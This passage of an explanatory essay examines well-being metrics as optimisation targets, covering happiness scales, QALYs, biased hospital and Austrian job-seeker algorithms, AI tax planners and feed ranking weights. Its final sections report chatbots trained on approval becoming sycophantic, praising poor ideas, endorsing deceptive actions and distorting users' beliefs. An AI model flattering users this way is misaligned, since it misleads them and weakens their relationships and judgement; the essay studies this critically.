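| Group B | 5% | 65% | 30% | 1.25 | 3.15 |

Group A leads on the first scoring and group B on the second. Both scorings keep the answers in the right order, so the answers give no reason to prefer either scoring. The second makes the step from low to middle three times as large as the step from middle to high, which helps group B because so few of its members are at the bottom. The groups tie when the lower step is a third larger than the upper one, because B's advantage at the lower step (95 per cent of its members are above low, against 80 per cent of A's) then offsets A's advantage at the upper step (50 per cent of its members are at high, against 30 per cent of B's). If the lower step is relatively larger than that, B leads.

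If group A had been ahead at both steps, no scoring that kept the answers in order could have put group B first. Bond and Lang think that even this would not show that group A is happier, because people who give the same answer are not all equally happy. In a draft of the paper, Bond and Lang (2016) explain that researchers often assume happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and estimate the curve's centre and width from the answers. In one of their examples, the first group answers low, middle and high in shares of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, and the second in shares of 19, 53 and 28. The second group is ahead at both steps, and its estimated average is higher, at 0.60 against 0.50. But its curve is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59, which implies that more of its members are extremely unhappy.

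One can then replace each person's happiness *x* with −e^(−3*x*), which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the distances at the unhappy end. The averages become about −1.09 for the first group and −1.36 for the second, so the first group now has the higher average. Some stretch of this kind will reverse the result whenever the two curves differ in width, and in large samples they almost always do. The 2019 version reverses standard results in nine areas of happiness research. According to the draft, the finding that children make people less happy disappears under such a change.

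Several researchers have replied that a reversal can be possible but unlikely. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, point out that reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and they cite evidence that people space their answers roughly evenly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) tested the objection on a large collection of published estimates. About 60 per cent could change sign under some rescaling that kept the order of the answers. With the average unevenness that people show in practice, the share fell to 25 per cent, and almost no statistically significant results reversed.

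Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared people's ratings of their feelings with what they did next. The lower people rated a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave, and the relation was close to a straight line. Kaiser and Oswald call these departures "get-me-out-of-here actions". They do not claim that people consult such ratings when deciding to leave.

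This is good evidence that the numbers contain information about feelings, which Bond and Lang do not dispute, but weaker evidence that the points are evenly spaced in happiness. Even if each extra point lowers the chance of quitting a job by the same amount, the spacing is even only if the chance of quitting falls evenly as happiness rises. Bond and Lang make a similar point about school tests, whose scores predict wages although nobody thinks every point represents the same amount of learning.

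The replies seem to hold for large, well-established effects, but less well for close comparisons like the one between groups A and B. A researcher can call a small difference insignificant and draw no conclusion, but an optimising system has to choose an action even when the scores are close, and its choice may then depend on how the scale is spaced.

### Who sets the weights

Whoever builds an index must also decide how much each part counts. VanderWeele and colleagues give all twelve answers equal weight, but they also publish averages without the two questions about financial worries, because scholars disagree about whether money is part of well-being or a means to it. India scores higher than Sweden without those questions (7.43 to 7.04) but lower with them (6.87 to 7.10). The published figures imply that Indians averaged about 4.1 on the financial questions and Swedes about 7.4, so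 Sweden moves ahead once these questions get more than about a tenth of the total weight, and the full index gives them a sixth.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose judging AI systems by their effect on an index of this type. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated their weights against data and that the framework needs "democratic specification". They also want safeguards so that a gain in one area cannot hide a serious loss in another. A weighted average alone cannot prevent this, since a large enough gain in happiness will always offset a loss of health.

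Researchers can also derive weights from survey data by estimating how strongly factors such as income and health predict people's answers to the ladder question. Helliwell and colleagues do this with six factors, but only to explain the differences between countries. They rank countries by the ladder answers themselves. They argue that any index would reflect their own judgement about what to include, and they prefer to leave that judgement to respondents. This is a fair objection to indices, although somebody also chose the ladder question. If people who answer it think mostly of money and status, weights derived from it will favour money and status too.

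The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot proposed a more direct method in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They listed 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between hypothetical options that improved different aspects. If people are typically indifferent between one extra point of health and two extra points of excitement, health gets twice the weight of excitement. Happiness and life satisfaction earned high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom, so the respondents evidently cared about more than their own satisfaction.

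This method lets ordinary people set the trade-offs. It suits a desire theory best, so adaptive preferences can distort its weights too. The weights also describe an average respondent, and a monk's may be quite different. They hold only for small changes from where people are now, which is a problem for an optimising system powerful enough to make large ones. For example, a woman with many friends and little money will trade friendship for money at a different rate once she is rich and lonely.

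### Facts with values inside them

Researchers make choices like these throughout the science of well-being. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls many of the field's findings "mixed claims", meaning empirical claims about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgement. "Losing a job lowers flourishing" is a mixed claim because calling the average of those twelve answers "flourishing" assumes that purpose and character belong to a good life. Values also enter other sciences, for instance when researchers choose which disease to study, but the findings there can usually be stated without a value judgement.

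Alexandrova thinks that scientists should keep mixed claims, which include a value judgement, rather than report only that people who lose their jobs give lower answers to twelve questions. The narrower report would not help an official who wants to know whether unemployment is bad for people, and the researchers would still have needed some view of a good life to choose the questions.

Alexandrova argues that mixed claims can be objective if researchers state the value judgements behind a measure, check whether these are controversial and, if they are, consult the people concerned, including those whose well-being they measure. In some projects, these people help to design the measure from the start. These steps protect the public from researchers who impose their own values and from those who have not noticed that they are relying on any.

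VanderWeele and colleagues partly meet this standard. They explain why they left out community and spiritual life, and they publish results with and without money included. But their index also has a question that gives a higher score to people who give up happiness now for more of it later, and someone who values spontaneity could object that this reflects a particular ideal of character. Consultation would reveal the objection, but if people still disagreed afterwards, somebody would have to decide whether to keep the question.

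### A standard for engineers

Engineers face the same choices when they assess whether a product is good for people. In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010, a voluntary guide to assessing how automated systems affect human well-being. Designers who follow it consider twelve domains: life satisfaction, feelings, psychological well-being, health, work, education, community, culture, the economy, the environment, government and human settlements. They combine subjective data, such as answers to the life satisfaction question, with objective data on people's circumstances.

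Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, describe a procedure for assessing well-being and propose an extended version of it. Designers first work with users and other affected people to identify what the system might change. They then build a dashboard of indicators, collect data and use the results to improve the system, repeating these steps for as long as it is in use. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company develops an AI assistant that suggests games and reading to parents of small children. The company consults parents, nurseries, regulators and civil society groups, and one risk it considers is that parents will spend less time with their children. Turning such conversations into indicators is hard, and van der Maden and colleagues say that designers still lack methods for connecting small qualitative studies of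 well-being to large-scale metrics.

A volunteer working group at the IEEE selected the standard's indicators, mostly from existing surveys and indices. The team behind a product then decides which indicators are relevant. Users and other affected people can advise the team, but they have no veto unless the company gives them one. A company could therefore consult everyone and still drop the indicator on which its product does worst.

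A dashboard shows its indicators side by side without combining them into one score. That works for a design team, which can argue about the figures. A system that has to pick the highest-scoring action cannot use the dashboard until somebody decides how to weigh the indicators against each other, for example how many minutes with a parent are worth as much as a given gain in a child's vocabulary.

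## Health and productive citizenship as targets in public systems

A health service choosing between a pain clinic and a cancer drug needs a way to compare relief from pain with extra years of life. Many health services use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies length of life by a weight for its quality. Other public systems have targets such as days in work or total income, which measure what a person contributes at least as much as how well their life is going.

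### How a QALY gets its weights

The weights run from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health, as *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* explains. A year in perfect health counts as one QALY, and so do two years at a weight of 0.5. Some countries also use negative weights for conditions that people consider worse than death.

The weights come from surveys. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a condition and asks how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years with it. Someone who answers "six" gives the condition a weight of 0.6. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living with the condition and taking a treatment that restores perfect health with probability *p* but otherwise kills. The weight is the value of *p* at which the person finds the two options equally good. Someone who hates risk might refuse the treatment unless *p*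 is at least 0.9 and still answer "six" in the time trade-off, so the weight depends partly on the method.

Because no survey could cover every condition, the most widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels for each, which makes 3,125 combinations. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, each respondent usually values several hypothetical combinations, and researchers estimate the rest by regression.

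### Whether to ask the public or patients

Suppose the public rates a condition 0.6 and patients who have it rate it 0.8. Ten more years of life with the condition then count as 6 QALYs by the public's rating and 8 by the patients'. Curing the condition for ten years adds 4 QALYs by the public's rating and 2 by the patients'. Using the patients' rating therefore raises the calculated benefit of keeping people with the condition alive and lowers the calculated benefit of curing them.

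The choice between the public's weight and the patients' weight can reverse a decision. Suppose a health service can either give one patient ten more years with the condition or cure two others of it for ten years. The cures produce more QALYs under the public's weight (8 against 6), but the longer life produces more under the patients' weight (8 against 4).

*Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* gives the main arguments for using the public's values and for using patients' values. The public pays for most health systems, which is a reason to use its values. But the systems exist to improve patients' health, and patients know their condition, while most other people can only imagine it. People who imagine becoming disabled tend to think about the change from their present health rather than how they would adapt.

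Adaptation to illness or disability is hard to judge, as are the adaptive preferences that worried Sen and Nussbaum. Two people may both rate their health at 0.8 when one is a wheelchair user who has found work and friends that suit her and the other is a man with chronic pain who no longer hopes to play with his children.

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* widens the choice between public and patients by separating who answers from what they value. Patients can value a hypothetical condition, and members of the public can value their own current health. Surveys of patients with one disease are usually too small and too uniform to produce weights for the whole questionnaire, but a large, varied sample of people valuing their own health might produce them. *Whom should we ask* adds that past experience can count too. People who have recovered from a condition know life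 both with and without it, although they may not remember it accurately.

Countries differ in whose values they use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service, uses the public's values, as does its Dutch counterpart, while the Swedish agency that decides on drug subsidies prefers patients' values. The choice affects how much a service will pay for a treatment. NICE long treated £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the usual limit, and in December 2025 the British government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. At the new upper limit, and without discounting future years, a service could pay up to £140,000 for the ten-year cure using the public's weight, but only £70,000 using the patients'.

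### The disability-rights objection

With either weight, ten more years with the condition count for less than ten more years in perfect health, which count as 10 QALYs. Disability-rights groups object that QALYs therefore make a disabled person's life less worth saving. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, made this argument in a 2019 report and called for a ban on QALYs in public health insurance. Since 2010, the Affordable Care Act has barred Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services barred organisations it funds from denying care on the basis of any measure that gives less value to extending a person's life because they are disabled.

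Raising the weight to 1 would remove the discount on years lived with the condition, but then curing the condition would count for nothing. If *q* is the weight, ten more years with the condition are worth 10*q* and curing it for ten years is worth 10(1 − *q*), so raising one value lowers the other by the same amount. No weight can give full value to both, whether it comes from patients or the public.

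One solution is to stop using the same weight for both purposes. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, also reports a measure that gives every added year of life the same value whatever the patient's health. Its drawback is that it gives a drug no credit for making those added years healthier.

Defenders of QALYs also reply that NICE mostly compares treatments for people with the same disease, and that its committees can depart from the calculation. The objection is weaker for NICE than for a hospital that is short of ventilators and has to decide whom to save. But it still applies, because NICE's price limit also covers life-extending drugs, and a drug that keeps disabled people alive reaches the limit at a lower price.

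### Costs in place of illness

QALYs measure health, whereas the American hospital software from the first section predicted costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of this difference in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which studied about 6,100 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The software used each patient's insurance records, but not race, to produce a risk score. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments.

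The researchers checked the scores against medical records. At the threshold for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the admission threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, without any change to what the algorithm predicted. Changing the prediction target had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained several models on the same data, and Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group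 when the model predicted total costs and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic illnesses.

The software's manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. It and the researchers then tested a score that combined predicted health with predicted costs. With this score, the excess of illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84 per cent. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, estimates that the software covers 70 million Americans a year, and that all software of this kind covers 150 to 200 million.

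In October 2019 New York's health and insurance authorities wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, and told it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. A 2024 federal rule bans discrimination through any software that supports decisions about patients. It also requires hospitals to look for tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This second requirement would probably not have covered Optum's software, because race was not an input and the bias came from the target.

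Illness might not be the ideal target either. The sickest patients are not always those whom extra nursing would help most, so a hospital that wants to do the most good with a limited number of nurses would have to predict how much extra care would help each patient. Austria's employment service faced the same difficulty with work.

### Days in work

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system in 2016 to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. Its official name was AMAS, but most people called it the AMS algorithm. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), the agency wanted to make its advice more efficient and its support more effective, and to prevent arbitrary decisions.

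Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the system's design from official documents. The system used a short-term and a long-term definition of success and counted only unsubsidised jobs. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the support each group could expect.

| Predicted prospects | Rule | Support |
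|---|---|---|
| High | At least a 66 per cent chance of 90 days' work within 7 months | Quick placement, few courses |
| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive help, with all measures available |
| Low | At most a 25 per cent chance of 180 days' work within 24 months | 90 to 95 per cent of measures, but no expensive specialised training |

The predictions used age group, sex, citizenship, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, career history, the regional job market and the length of unemployment. They left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, according to a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

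The definition of success was narrower than the agency's legal duties. Under the employment service law, as summarised by the lower court and set out in the ruling, the agency must look for jobs that match people's wishes as far as possible. Under the short-term definition, a nurse who spends 90 days packing boxes counts as a success, regardless of what she wanted or what the job pays. Allhutter and colleagues found that the agency had chosen the time periods, but the company that built the system did not explain why. Austria's Ombudsman Board also criticised this.

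Most of the public criticism concerned discrimination. In the model the company published, being female lowered a person's score by 0.14, and caring duties lowered it further, but only for women. The agency's head defended both choices, saying that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market and that caring duties had hardly any effect on men's chances.

This is a reasonable defence of the prediction, since a model that ignored discrimination by employers would overestimate women's chances. But an accurate prediction can still lead to an unfair allocation of support, and in this system the deduction could increase or reduce a woman's support, depending on her chance before it was applied. The 0.14 is subtracted from the logarithm of the odds. If it applied equally in both models, it would lower a chance of 67 per cent to about 64, moving a woman from the high group to the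 medium group, where she is entitled to more help. It would also lower a chance of 27 per cent to about 24, moving her into the low group, where she can't take the expensive courses.

Allhutter and colleagues also feared a feedback loop. People in the low group would get less training and so find fewer jobs, and these results would then enter the data for the next version and appear to confirm the prediction. The agency replied that its advisers could overrule the system and that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people in either the high or the low group. It also said that it had set the thresholds so that doubtful cases would tend to fall into the medium group, where mistakes would do least harm.

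The second answer matters most, because a person's chance of finding work is different from how much a course would raise it. Suppose a course lifts one jobseeker's chance from 20 to 40 per cent and another's from 60 to 65. A service that wanted to put as many people in work as possible would train the first, but under the three groups, the second gets the place. The agency's experience may show that cases like the first are rare, but it is evidence about averages, and a few courses may still work very well for people with poor prospects.

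The company reported that 80 to 91 per cent of predictions were correct for the groups it chose to publish. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the model on data about young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it would misclassify more than 30 per cent of them. It tended to put women wrongly in the high group, where they would have received less support, whereas the critics had mainly feared that women would end up in the low group. Most of the corrections the researchers tried made the results fairer without reducing accuracy. These findings may not hold for older jobseekers, and the agency planned to give people under 25 full support in any case.

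### The Austrian court cases

The agency piloted the system and intended to make it compulsory for advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it from that date unless the agency could point to a suitable legal basis. A lower court overturned the ban in December 2020. Three years later Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled that judgment and sent the case back, relying on a new European Court of Justice ruling about credit scores. Under that ruling, a score can count as an automated decision if the person who formally decides relies on it heavily. European law generally prohibits such automated decisions, so the lower court had to find out how much the advisers would really rely on the system.

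On 1 September 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court (BVwG) again ruled for the Public Employment Service (AMS). The court found that advisers interviewed every jobseeker, were trained to question the system's result, and could change a classification without the system changing it back. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

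The victory came too late to save the system. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had forced the agency to delete everything in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and its head said he would not revive the project. The five years of litigation were about whether a person or a program had classified each jobseeker, and nobody asked the courts to decide whether days in work was the right thing to predict.

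### Social credit in China

China has no national score that rates each citizen's behaviour, though many people outside the country believe it does. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for a "social credit system" to make government, business and the courts more trustworthy. Much of what followed consists of company records, such as unpaid taxes and safety violations. Foreign reports often confuse the state's system with Sesame Credit, a commercial product from the payments company Ant.

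The part with the most serious consequences for individuals is a blacklist. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people who could obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, but do not. They cannot buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains, among other restrictions. By mid-2019 officials had counted nearly 27 million blocked attempts to buy air tickets. The blacklist is a harsh way to enforce a specific legal duty. It does not use points or rate anyone's life as a whole, and people can get off it by obeying the judgment.

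Some local pilots of China's social credit system come closer to the popular picture of it. Simina Mistreanu, in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018), described the scheme in Rongcheng, a coastal city where residents started with 1,000 points. They lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act. Residents with high grades got cheaper heating and better terms on bank loans. City officials decided that one heroic act would offset six traffic tickets, much as the designers of a well-being index set its weights. But the score measured how useful and obedient residents were rather than how well their lives were going.

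In December 2020 the central government restrained the pilots by issuing guidance that local authorities should base penalties on law rather than on rules they had invented. The schemes seem to have been popular. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users for a paper published in 2019, and around 80 per cent approved of social credit. However, it is hard to know how freely people answer such questions in an authoritarian state, or which schemes they had in mind.

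None of these schemes is strictly an optimising system, because officials add up points or names by fixed rules. Researchers have built systems that search for the best policy, but so far only for simulated economies and laboratory games.

### Planners that model the people they govern

Zheng, Trott and colleagues built one such planner in *The AI Economist* (2020). In their simulated economy, workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses in exchange for coins. Each worker learns by trial and error to earn as many coins as possible for the least effort. A planner sets the income tax rates and shares the revenue out equally. It also learns by trial and error, adjusting the rates as the workers adapt to them.

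The planner maximises equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total coins the workers earn. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same, and is calculated from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. An economy that earns 800 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores 400, the same as one that earns 400 coins with perfect equality. Raising equality from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore increases the score as long as total income falls by less than a sixth.

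In the simulation, the planner's taxes scored about 16 per cent higher than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. When people played a simplified version of the game for money, the planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula, so the advantage did not clearly carry over to human players.

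The planner's objective is close to productive citizenship with a correction for inequality. The simulated workers dislike effort, but effort is not part of the planner's score. A tax that makes everyone work to exhaustion for a few more coins therefore counts as an improvement if equality stays the same. The researchers also tried an objective based on the workers' own satisfaction, which includes effort, and they decided which one to use.

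In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues relied on people's votes instead of writing a formula for the good outcome. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. Each player received coins, usually with one player getting many more than the others, and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule then divided it among the players. After playing under two different rules, people voted for the one they preferred.

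The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained a planner to find the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players, and tested that rule against three familiar ones with new groups of people. One split the fund equally, another returned to each player whatever their own contributions had earned, and a third paid players according to the share of their coins they had contributed. The planner's rule won a majority of votes against each of them. It rewarded players for the share they gave, so a poor player who contributed 2 coins out of 2 did better than a rich one who contributed 2 out of 10. It returned almost nothing to players who kept most of their coins.

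The main difference between the two planners is that Zheng and colleagues decided in advance how much equality was worth, while Koster and colleagues let the players decide. This makes the second approach more democratic, but the researchers still made important choices. They decided who could vote, gave each player one vote, and limited the question to how to divide a fund. Maximising votes also does not protect a minority when the majority gains by exploiting it. Koster and colleagues raise this danger and do not propose handing government to such a system.

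*LLM Economist* (Karten et al., 2025) replaces the simple simulated workers of earlier research with a language model. The model played up to 100 personas, each with an income and background drawn from US census statistics, and chose how much each would work. A second language model proposed changes to the US income tax brackets and learned from the results. Its taxes produced higher total welfare than the Saez formula, and regular votes among the personas increased welfare further.

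Language models can be used to simulate workers with circumstances that simpler simulations leave out, such as a sick parent or a dislike of night shifts. They also make it easier to mistake a simulation for consultation. The personas' votes are predictions of how people with certain incomes and jobs might vote, and the paper did not test the taxes on real workers. If the model's output misrepresents what a night-shift cleaner cares about, the planner optimises for the wrong thing, and the cleaner has no chance to correct it.

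## Engagement, approval and flourishing scores in feeds and chatbots

Companies that run feeds and chatbots record enormous numbers of real clicks, comments and ratings every day, so they don't need simulated personas to find out how people react. They use these reactions to decide what to show next. The reactions cost almost nothing to collect and arrive within seconds, so they are far more convenient than a survey of life satisfaction. But each one records a person's response at a particular moment, while well-being is about how their whole life goes.

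### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens Facebook, the software gathers the posts it could show her and predicts how likely she is to like each one, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score(post) = Σ P(action) × weight(action)

A model of past behaviour produces the probabilities, while the company sets the weights, which have the same role as the measure *m* in the first section's formula.

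In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. He gave well-being as the reason, saying research suggested that people benefit from using social media to keep up with those they care about, but that passively reading articles or watching videos may not be as good for them. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

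Facebook's weights became public in 2021, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to journalists. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in The Wall Street Journal, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30. The software also adjusted the points based on the relationship between the two people.

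Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a substantial comment a weight of 30. A user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a photo of her friend's baby and a 1 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. She has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post about immigration and a 3 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it, so that post scores 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 and appears first. The photo would appear first only if the weight for a comment were below 7.5.

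Facebook had used meaningful interaction as a proxy for well-being, and comments as a proxy for meaningful interaction. The second proxy is easier to fault, since condolences after a funeral and an exchange of insults both consist of substantial comments. Hagey and Horwitz report that a political party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that the new formula had led it to increase its share of negative posts from about half to 80 per cent. This is only the party's own account, but it is plausible, because a party that wants more readers has an incentive to write posts that draw comments.

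Facebook revised the weights several times. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in The Washington Post, reports that the angry-face reaction started at five times the value of a like, dropped to four times in 2018 and reached zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. After the last change, people saw less misinformation and violent content and used Facebook as much as before.

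In 2019 the company also began asking some users which posts were worth their time, and using the answers to predict what others would say. In August 2021 it announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Staff made these corrections after noticing particular harms. The formula had worked as designed throughout, so examining it would not have shown them what to correct.

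### What people engage with and what they ask for

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the top tweets in Twitter users' personalised, engagement-based timelines with the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 users and collected both sets of tweets with a browser extension. The participants rated the tweets without being told which set each came from. They judged whether a tweet's author was angry and whether a political tweet attacked the other side. They also said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

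Of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 per cent and 38 per cent in the chronological timeline. Reading the algorithm's selection left participants with a worse opinion of the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but did not prefer its political tweets.

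The researchers then re-ranked the tweets according to what each participant said they wanted to see. These timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But participants were less keen on tweets from the other political side, so the new ranking also tilted political content towards their own side, which may have worsened another problem that people worry about in feeds.

Whether the trade-off is good depends on what the feed is for. The new ranking is better if the feed exists to give each reader what she would choose on reflection. But if it should also help citizens understand their opponents, a tweet she does not want may still be worth showing, partly for other people's sake. The experiment could not show whether either timeline improved anyone's life, because participants rated tweets, not their lives. A real feed would also have to predict stated preferences from a few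 survey answers, whereas the researchers already had each person's answer for every tweet.

### How approval trains a chatbot

A chatbot writes its own answers rather than ranking existing posts, but companies can still train it on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers typically train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Combining the choices of raters who disagree is a further problem, but even with a single rater, the chatbot learns to produce the answers she prefers when she reads them.

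Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training a chatbot on users' immediate reactions works well when people can judge an answer straight away, as with working code or a clear explanation. It works less well for advice about a marriage, where the pleasant answer and the useful one often differ. The results of such advice appear weeks later, and the company may never learn of them. Even if it does, nobody can tell which of the chatbot's many replies made the difference, so training relies on the immediate reactions instead. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being.

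Training on approval predictably leads to sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them without justification. A clear example is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy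 in its release process, and it released the update based on the good test and trial results.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common sycophancy was and its effects. They gave 11 leading models descriptions of people's actions and compared the models' replies with human ones. The models endorsed the actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did, including in cases that involved deception or manipulation.

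In one experiment, about 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to one that did not simply take their side. The first group was about a quarter more convinced that they were in the right, and about a tenth less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

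A thumbs-up rating would therefore have rewarded the version that left people less inclined to make up with a friend. The experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, so it does not show that the friendships suffered, and some participants may have been in the right. "Dependence" is also a strong word for wanting to use a product again, though a longer trial had similar results. In that trial, described by Ruan and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact and more likely to return to the chatbot.

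Ratings can mislead outside experiments as well. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In one example, a user asks whether her partner is being manipulative, and the chatbot says yes without asking anything further. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort beliefs, while milder problems appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The affected users at first rated these conversations positively.

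### Counting the people who come back

In August 2025, just over three months after the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave her boyfriend rather than tell her the answer.

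In the same statement, the company says it looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It adds that its goals match its users' because people will want to keep subscribing if ChatGPT really helps them.

People often return to a chatbot because it helped them. A person who gets her lab results explained clearly will probably come back with the next set. But Cheng and colleagues found that people were also more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them. A count of returning users doesn't distinguish the patient from a lonely man who asks ChatGPT every night whether his family has wronged him, and he might even report that he always gets what he came for.

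*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation by The New York Times, suggests that the count mattered in practice. The version of GPT-4o OpenAI had to withdraw had done well in tests partly because users were more likely to come back to it each day. The article reports that in October 2025, two months after the statement about goals, the head of ChatGPT circulated a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Such a target is normal for a business, but it gives staff a reason to keep whatever brings people back.

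When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that sycophantic replies in its tests had fallen from 14.5 per cent with the earlier model to under 6 per cent. In October it estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people.

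OpenAI reported that, with the help of more than 170 clinicians, it had cut unsuitable replies in these areas by 65 to 80 per cent. When the clinicians judged the same replies, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. These figures measure how well the model responds to people in trouble. They do not measure whether the other 99 per cent of users are better off for using ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise.

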